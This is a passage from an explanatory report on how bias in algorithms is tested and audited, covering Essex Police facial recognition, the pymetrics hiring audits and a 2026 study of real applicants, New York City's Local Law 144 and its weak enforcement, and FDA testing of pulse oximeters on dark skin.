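Jennings's second reason for the pause is that the system produced three false alerts in nine days in August 2025. One came from a tiny watchlist picture that the system should have rejected. Corsight had reconfigured the software to reject such pictures after an earlier false alert, but the fix had evidently failed. Another came from a side-on photograph of a missing child, which scored 75 against a stranger's face. The laboratory saw no false alert above 61, but it had used good portraits, so its test could not show how the system would behave with the worst pictures on a real watchlist.

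During the pause, Corsight raised the minimum picture quality and told the force that it had reduced the gap in correct identifications. This would have been a good time to test the change by sending the same actors past the old and new versions. Essex does not appear to have published rates by group for the changed software. Its revised policy still relies on the two original studies as evidence that a threshold of 55 is fair, and the force's evidence for the improvement is Corsight's own statement.

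At the earlier rate of about ten arrests a month, seven months without the cameras meant perhaps 70 fewer arrests, unless police found those people in other ways. The effect on crime was probably smaller than one would expect from that number. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026), the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments.

The public did not learn of the pause until March 2026, when the ICO disclosed it after auditing the force. Both studies came out the same month, although the force had discussed their results with the ethics committee four months earlier.

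### Back in use

Essex resumed live face recognition in April 2026. In the policy it issued that month, Essex Police (2026) keeps the threshold at 55 and expects fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. That limit is very loose. It would have allowed about 2,600 false alerts for the 2.6 million faces scanned before the pause, when the force recorded four.

Under the policy, the force will also test for bias again when equipment or software changes, if it considers this necessary. Police volunteers regularly walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment to check that the system recognises them. This can expose a faulty camera, but there are too few volunteers to reveal a ten-point gap between groups. The force also plans to review alerts and their outcomes by ethnicity every quarter, but this review will not count the people the system misses.

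In its first 22 deployments after the pause, the system scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, with 57 arrests and no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The vans were still operating in Basildon and Southend in late October, according to Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026).

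The lack of false alerts is not evidence that the repairs worked. At the earlier rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce about 0.5 false alerts on average, so having none was more likely than not even without the repairs. The system now issues more than three times as many alerts per face scanned, which may be because the software misses fewer people or because the police choose places where more wanted people pass. To find out whether the system still recognises Black people more often than white people, Essex would have to send actors past the cameras again.

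## A hiring tool tested before release and audited after it: pymetrics

The US hiring company pymetrics tested its models for racial gaps before employers used them. This was safer than the approach of Essex Police, who began scanning the public without reliable error rates for each group. The company also paid university researchers to inspect its testing, and after an audit in 2020 they concluded that it had passed. It later gave its records to a second research team, which reported in May 2026 that it had found adverse impact on Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions it could test.

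### From online games to a recommendation

Pymetrics screened applicants for large employers before the interview stage. It replaced CVs with at least twelve short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. The founders argued that behaviour reveals more than a personality questionnaire does. Screening without CVs could in principle also help people whose CVs had held them back.

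Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how the company built a model for a job:

1. The employer picked 50 to 100 high performers in the role, and they played the games.
2. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of earlier players to stand in for the likely applicants.
3. A data scientist trained a model to tell the two groups apart from measurements of how they played. Applicants who played like the high performers would get high scores.
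4. The data scientist ran the model on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex, with equal shares from each group.
5. The company released the model only if it met the four-fifths rule at two cut-offs, the 50th percentile of scores (usually the minimum for "recommended") and the 70th ("highly recommended").

The models never received an applicant's race or sex as an input. If a model failed the test, the data scientist looked for another combination of game measurements that still predicted well but produced a smaller gap. If no combination worked, staff could ask the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples. They released only models that passed the test.

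In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car must pass before anyone drives it. The company also said it repeated the test every year on actual applicants and replaced any model that failed. Its founder, Frida Polli, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard" and that most common hiring practices fail it.

### The audit the company paid for

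In summer 2020, four computer scientists from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' documents, source code and the records of seven finished models. The company had picked five at random from recent work and supplied a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The auditors spent most of their time on the seventh, which came with its full data.

They found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also tried to trick the software with doctored data, as a dishonest employer might by supplying examples from only one demographic group. Each time, the software produced either a model that passed the test or no model at all.

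The code did not prevent a careless data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Missing data could also have distorted the bias test. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median result for all players, but some racial groups had more missing results than others, and groups often played differently. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the impact ratios hardly changed. The model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, though an employer that wanted only the top tenth of applicants could not rely on that result.

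Wilson and his colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within limits they had agreed with the company beforehand. They did not question its choice of the four-fifths rule, examine whether the games predict job performance, or look at combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. They also could not establish whether the test group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They thought the yearly retests were a reasonable safeguard against this problem, but they relied on the company's account of the retests and did not check them.

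### How independent was it?

Pymetrics paid the money as a grant to the university, in full, before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned. They could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem, much as Buolamwini and Gebru had given companies advance notice. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, promised not to work for a competitor. He has made the contract and budget public on his web page *Algorithm Audits*.

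The 2021 paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, but it states that these four did not alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors also wrote a report without the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The public version omits a section on how pymetrics trains its models, which the auditors removed at the company's request.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the audit far more thorough than one commissioned by HireVue, another hiring software company, whose auditor reviewed documents and held discussions without analysing any data. But it pointed out that the Northeastern team did not disclose specific bias figures for finished models. It also recommended that auditors generally not assume good faith. Wilson and his colleagues had assumed that the code and data they received were representative, although they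 did watch an employee build and release a model.

Ryan Carrier went further, telling HR Brew (2022) that without common standards, reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue were not audits. Carrier runs ForHumanity, which offers a course for AI auditors.

The payment terms dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest. The narrow scope was a bigger weakness, because a company can present a correct but narrow finding as a broader one. According to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli said the company had hired the team to ensure that its tests did not have a disparate impact by race or gender. But the auditors had checked whether the pre-release bias test worked as described, not how real applicants fared.

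### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The paper counted an application as selected if the model recommended it and as rejected if not, since a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

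They first pooled all the applications, as the company's own researchers had done in an earlier paper, and then tested each position separately:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
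| Positions with adverse impact | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule when applications to all positions are pooled. But about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, a quarter of their total, went to the 82 positions that still showed adverse impact on them after the correction. Recommending Black applicants for those positions as often as the most selected group would have added 11,513 recommendations and raised their recommendation rate there by about 29 percentage points.

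Results looked even worse for Black women when the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex: 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase probably comes from the method, because the best of many small groups tends to have a higher selection rate than the best of a few large ones.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a company screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants:

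| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the selection rates are equal when the two jobs are pooled. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing when the warehouse model selects other Black applicants at a higher rate.

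Sarah Bana, an economist and co-author of the study, gives a similar example in Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, and says it is roughly what the team found. But large gaps in opposite directions cannot be the main explanation, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants after the correction. Dilution by jobs with no gap probably matters more. In an invented example with figures close to the real ones, a quarter of each group's applications go to jobs where the tool recommends 30% of Black and 58% of white applicants, and the rest go to jobs where it recommends 58% of both. The pooled rate for Black applicants is then 51%, so the pooled impact ratio is 0.88, which passes, although the ratio in the first set of jobs is only 0.52.

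The US guidelines apply the rule to each job because they are meant to detect discrimination by a particular employer. Bommasani and his colleagues therefore call the pooled analysis improper, or at least incomplete. Official guidance for New York City's audit law nevertheless appears to tell auditors to merge data from several employers. Pooling only the management jobs also hid the problem. Their average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 9 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact before the correction.

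### Ruling out chance in hundreds of tests

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the *z* score was at least 1.96, so a low ratio based on only a few applicants did not count.

This standard works well for one position but less well for hundreds. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 772 tests will produce about 39 false alarms on average even when no model favours anyone, though the four-fifths requirement would remove some. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. It starts from each test's *p* value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

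Suppose five tests give *p* values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without a correction, the first four are significant because they are below 0.05. The correction ranks the values from smallest to largest and compares them with rising limits, here 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest value that is within its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one, so the first three remain significant and the fourth does not. The procedure is designed so that, on average, no more than 5% of the results it counts as significant are false alarms.

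The corrected figure of 10.6% is the better estimate of how common the problem was. But an employer checking one of its own jobs runs only one test, so it has no reason to correct for other employers' jobs.

The correction does not remove every effect of chance. The researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate at that position, and choosing the comparison group after seeing the results makes large gaps more likely. But this applies to every group, and only 0.8% of positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, who were almost as numerous in the data as Black applicants. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result for Black applicants.

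### Why passing before release was not enough

Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. For example, someone who grew up poor may take fewer risks with the balloons. The models also learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been diverse. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence. Either explanation could explain a gap in a model's recommendations, but the test before release was supposed to detect such a gap whatever its cause.

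The most likely reason it did not is that the test group differed from the applicants. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white people and 45% of Black people in the test group, a ratio of 0.90. An investment bank then uses it, and the bank's white applicants resemble its current staff more closely than the white people in the test group did. If the model recommends 60% of the white applicants and still 45% of the Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.75, and the same model now fails.

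Pymetrics also reused models across positions. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, 42 of which served more than one employer. A model that passed testing once could therefore be used to assess several very different groups of applicants.

The company's data scientists used the same test group to choose among possible models and to approve the one they chose, which may have added to the problem. A model chosen because it did well on one group of people tends to do slightly worse on the next. With more than 10,000 people in the test group, this effect should be small, but it could matter for a model that had barely passed.

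The yearly retests should have caught such failures. Bommasani and his colleagues do not report whether pymetrics found and replaced any of the models behind the 82 positions, so it is unclear whether the retests failed or came too late for people who had already applied.

### How much the results prove

Race was unknown for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. More than half of the positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applications. That is plausible for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the people who stated their race differed from those who did not. An internal company study of about 40,000 people, which Wilson's team saw, eases this concern slightly because it found that willingness to answer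 was similar across groups.

Many of the applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. Some of the positions with adverse impact may therefore not have been subject to US employment law.

The data also end in 2022, the year pymetrics changed owners, so they cannot show how its current models perform. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

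Adverse impact does not prove discrimination or show that the models chose badly. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not check whether the games identify good workers. They also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Pymetrics had shown the Northeastern auditors the results of its own validation studies in confidence, and the auditors urged the company to publish them.

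The team also did not compare the models with the recruiters the models partly replaced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the team's own summary, says that these tools "increase racial bias", which goes beyond the evidence. In an earlier experiment with fictitious CVs at large US employers, applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in about 7% of positions. That experiment measured callbacks from employers, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6%, but it shows that hiring without pymetrics was not free of bias.

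Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent.

### An agreement without a veto

Pymetrics voluntarily gave the researchers its data under a contract, which the researchers printed with their paper. They had to show the company each publication 30 days in advance. During that time, the company could require them to delete its confidential information, and it could delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent application. It could not remove or change a finding. If the findings were negative, it could begin repairs and have the researchers describe those efforts in the paper.

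The company could have cut the study short. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. They would still have had the right to publish the results they already had.

The contract also makes the study hard to check. The researchers could not share the data without the company's consent and had to delete them within 24 hours of the agreement ending. Their access ended on 31 December 2025, five months before the results appeared. They have published their code, but other researchers would need new permission from the company to run it on the original records.

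According to Bana, no other independent team has had comparable access to a hiring company's data. She and her colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union has done for very large online platforms.

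## A law that requires published audits: New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for differences by race and sex within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it is the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But few employers have posted an audit, and the city hardly enforced the law in its first two years.

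An employer whose audit finds a large racial gap must publish the results but can keep using the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, confirms this in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), while warning that other laws still prohibit discrimination. The idea behind the law was that publicity would be enough, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would want to buy fairer ones.

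### Which tools count

The text that the New York City Council passed in November 2021 covers software that uses AI or statistical modelling to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use this output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement when it screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. DCWP later wrote rules that define the quoted phrase narrowly. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

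- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that a person or other evidence had pointed to.

An employer that ranks applicants by an AI score, a written test and an interview needs an audit if the AI score has 40% of the weight and the other two have 30% each. It does not need one if all three have equal weight and it never uses the AI score to overrule the other two. Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants while only one has to publish an audit. Applicants cannot see the weights, and recruiters may not follow them exactly.

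The law also applies only to people who have applied for a specific position, so an employer needs no audit to use AI to search stored CVs or invite people to apply. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), it also excludes software whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose the weights in order to discriminate. The study drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, in the second half of 2023. It concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules, so they were not neutral, but the wording of the rules supports them.

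Most employers license their tools from a developer, but the law makes only the employer responsible for complying. The city can regulate employers within its borders, while developers are often based elsewhere. This makes auditing harder, because the developer usually holds the data and knows how the tool works. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had great difficulty getting data from both employers and developers.

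### What an employer has to do

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone tested. In an invented example, the part of the summary that covers race might look like this:

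| | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 300 | 144 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Race unknown | 320 | | | |

The employer must also state where the data came from and when it began using the tool. It doesn't have to publish age or disability figures.

DCWP does not approve auditors. An auditor cannot audit a tool if they are employed by the employer or the developer, helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. A developer can commission an independent audit of its tool and pass the results to its customers, but each customer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

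Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and the notice must say which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

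The Rules of the City of New York set the fine at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later violation. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does a failure to give notice. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine might also apply per candidate, which would make the total far higher.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

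Some months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use AI in hiring, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, or posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish.

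Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. At $1,500 a day, penalties for a year of unlawful use total $547,500, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. An employer that expects bad figures can lawfully avoid the audit requirement by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Marissa Gerchick of the ACLU and her co-authors spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted an audit. According to an industry report, over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though the law would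 not cover many of these programs.

The city keeps no central register, so the researchers had to search employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job advertisements, as well as auditors' websites. Some companies replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the earlier figures lost access to them. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

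### What the published figures can hide

The audits that employers chose to publish look fairly good. In the reports that the students found, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues suspect this is partly because employers with worse figures could keep them private.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the previous result, even though it sounds much worse. If an audit reports 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be. Some low ratios will come from very small groups, and the law does not require auditors to report whether a gap is statistically significant. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was below four-fifths of the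 white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The figures may also have little to do with the employer that posts them. Auditors can pool data from several employers and different kinds of jobs, and the pymetrics records show how pooling can hide a gap in particular positions. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time, so a first-time user can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer posting the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the developer HireVue seemed to share some of the same results. The law allows this, but a reader who took the reports for four separate tests would overestimate the evidence.

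An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data, and DCWP has set no standards for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores didn't measure how the tool treats real people. Another used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for most applicants. DCWP does not let auditors guess race from names or other information. This rule prevents errors from wrong guesses, but it leaves all these applicants out of the impact ratios.

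Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and the race of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The group's selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool rejected every one, and highest if the tool selected every one. In the example above, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 135/620, or 22%, to 455/620, or 73%. If the white rate stays at 50%, the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.47, compared with the published 0.90.

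By this method, 70% of the published ratios for which the researchers could calculate limits might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 60 of the 320 unknown applicants would then be Black, and if the tool had rejected all 60, the ratio would be 0.75. Assuming that the tool rejected all of them is still pessimistic, so 28% is the share of ratios that might be below 0.8, not an estimate of how many are. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the law does not require this.

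Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often leave out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders on this basis. The rule can exclude groups too small to give a trustworthy ratio, such as a group of ten people, but it can also exclude large groups because it depends on a group's share of the data. In a pooled audit of a million applications, an auditor could omit a group of 19,000, far more than a reliable test needs.

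For tools that give scores, the median can be a misleading cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher:

| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above the overall median | 55% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Share in the overall top tenth | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |

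An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would publish a ratio of 0.82, although the ratio among the people it invites would be 0.64.

Auditors also calculate impact ratios differently. The law requires them to divide by the highest rate, which means no ratio can be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that was, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law sets no passing mark, but one auditor declared tools to have "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

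### What the law has achieved

Wright and colleagues credit the law with creating business for algorithm auditors and making more information about hiring tools public. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations. Before the law, researchers who wanted selection rates by race for a commercial hiring tool generally needed the developer's cooperation, as the pymetrics researchers did. Gerchick and colleagues could compile their 116 audits without any company's permission, and have released the figures for others to use.

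Some of the rules they criticise also have a practical purpose. An employer that hires 20 people a year cannot run a meaningful test on its own applicants alone, but pooling gives it a larger sample. A city that had never regulated algorithms could reasonably start with disclosure and see the results before setting a limit.

Gerchick and colleagues propose keeping the audit requirement but having employers send each audit to the city in a standard, machine-readable format. The city would publish all the audits in one place, and old audits would stay online. These changes would help people find and compare audits, but employers could still decide that their tools are out of scope. Preventing that would require a broader definition of the tools covered or a duty to report every hiring tool. Groves and colleagues are more pessimistic than Wright's team and conclude that the law has failed to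 create an effective auditing regime. Auditors do not agree on who counts as a legitimate auditor.

### Two years of weak enforcement

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints.

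The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a critical report in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints did not reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They work for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools under the law and so has a commercial interest in its enforcement.

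A working helpline would not have solved the problem, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone how much the employer relied on its score. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore miss most violations. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let DCWP investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review could detect employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

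The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this means little because it had done little to look for any. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more use of the technology office. But it declined to research why so few people complain, set up ways to find violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

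### New leadership in 2026

DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over early in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new division for research and data analysis. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

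These changes weaken the department's old excuse that it lacked money and expertise, but they have not yet led to a visible crackdown on hiring tools. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement as a possibility if DCWP carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. As of early December, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to be public.

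Local Law 25 of 2026 orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. In May, City Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The office would run an online complaint portal and could recommend enforcement, but not impose fines itself. Neither measure would widen the definition of a hiring tool or require employers to explain why they have not published an audit.

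## Medical algorithms: testing before sale and audits after it

Under Local Law 144, an employer can keep using a hiring tool whatever the audit results. US law is stricter about medical devices. Most that pose more than a low risk need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold. But a review before sale can reveal a racial gap only if the manufacturer has tested the device on enough people from each group. In its rules for the pulse oximeter, which hospitals use on nearly every patient, the FDA asked for far too few.

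A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much of each gets through, because oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two differently. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Like an AI system, an ordinary oximeter turns a measurement into an estimate with a formula that the manufacturer fitted to data from volunteers, although it does not use AI. If nearly all the volunteers have light skin, the formula may be less accurate for people with dark skin.

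### Two dark-skinned volunteers

To test an oximeter, a laboratory lowers the oxygen in the air that healthy volunteers breathe, then compares the oximeter's readings with direct measurements of blood from an artery. In 2013 the FDA recommended collecting at least 200 pairs of readings from at least ten people. It also recommended that at least two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, be "darkly pigmented". The agency did not define the term, and manufacturers did not have to follow the recommendations.

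Two people are too few to show how well a device works for a group. The FDA also judged accuracy by a single figure for all the volunteers together, the root mean square error:

*A*rms = √[mean of (SpO₂ − SaO₂)²]

Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. SpO₂ is the oximeter's reading of it, and SaO₂ is the value from the blood sample. For a finger clip, the FDA expected an error of no more than 3 percentage points. In a 2023 discussion paper, the FDA explained that with an error of 2 to 3 points, about two-thirds of readings are within 2 to 3 points of the true value and about 95% within 4 to 6.

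Suppose an oximeter's error is 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points for two dark-skinned ones, with equal numbers of readings from each person. The combined error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or 2.9 points, so the oximeter passes.

Many manufacturers may not have done even this much. Sleep Review reports that researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins University searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested dark-skinned volunteers without mentioning it, but a hospital choosing between products could not have known that.

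### Low oxygen that the oximeters missed

According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that oximeters performed worse on darker skin. The problem became widely known in 2020, when the covid pandemic had made doctors depend on the devices. A research team looked at hospital patients who had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which seldom alarm a doctor, the team counted how often the true oxygen level was below 88%, which is dangerously low.

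| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

A reassuring reading was therefore wrong about three times as often for Black patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and circulatory problems hardly changed them.

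These percentages are shares of the reassuring readings, not of the patients with low oxygen, so they are not false negative rates. If low oxygen was more common among the Black patients, a larger share of their reassuring readings would have been wrong even if the device was equally accurate for both groups. But the Michigan oximeters were also worse at distinguishing low oxygen from adequate oxygen in Black patients. When a measurement taken at low oxygen was compared with one taken at adequate oxygen, the oximeter gave the lower reading for the first about 84% of the time for Black patients and about 89% for white patients. Laboratory studies, in which researchers control the oxygen level, also suggest that some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin.

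An oximeter that reads too high can delay treatment. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, concluded that low oxygen probably goes undetected more often in Black patients than in white patients. Patients with undetected low oxygen fared worse in most of the studies, but the review found too little evidence to say firmly whether the resulting harm differs by race.

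### A stronger test that is still a draft

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that the agency issued on 7 January 2025, would replace the 2013 guidance:

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| People with dark skin | 2 or 15%, whichever is larger | At least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
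| How to assess skin colour | No method given | By eye on a standard scale, and with an instrument |
| Difference in average error between groups | No limit | Below 3.5 points when oxygen is at 70–85%, and below 1.5 points above that |

A test of 150 people would include at least 38 with the darkest skin. The laboratory would compare each volunteer's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten levels, and divide the volunteers into levels 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. It would also measure the colour with an instrument and calculate the individual typology angle (ITA):

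ITA = arctan[(*L** − 50)/*b**] × 180/π

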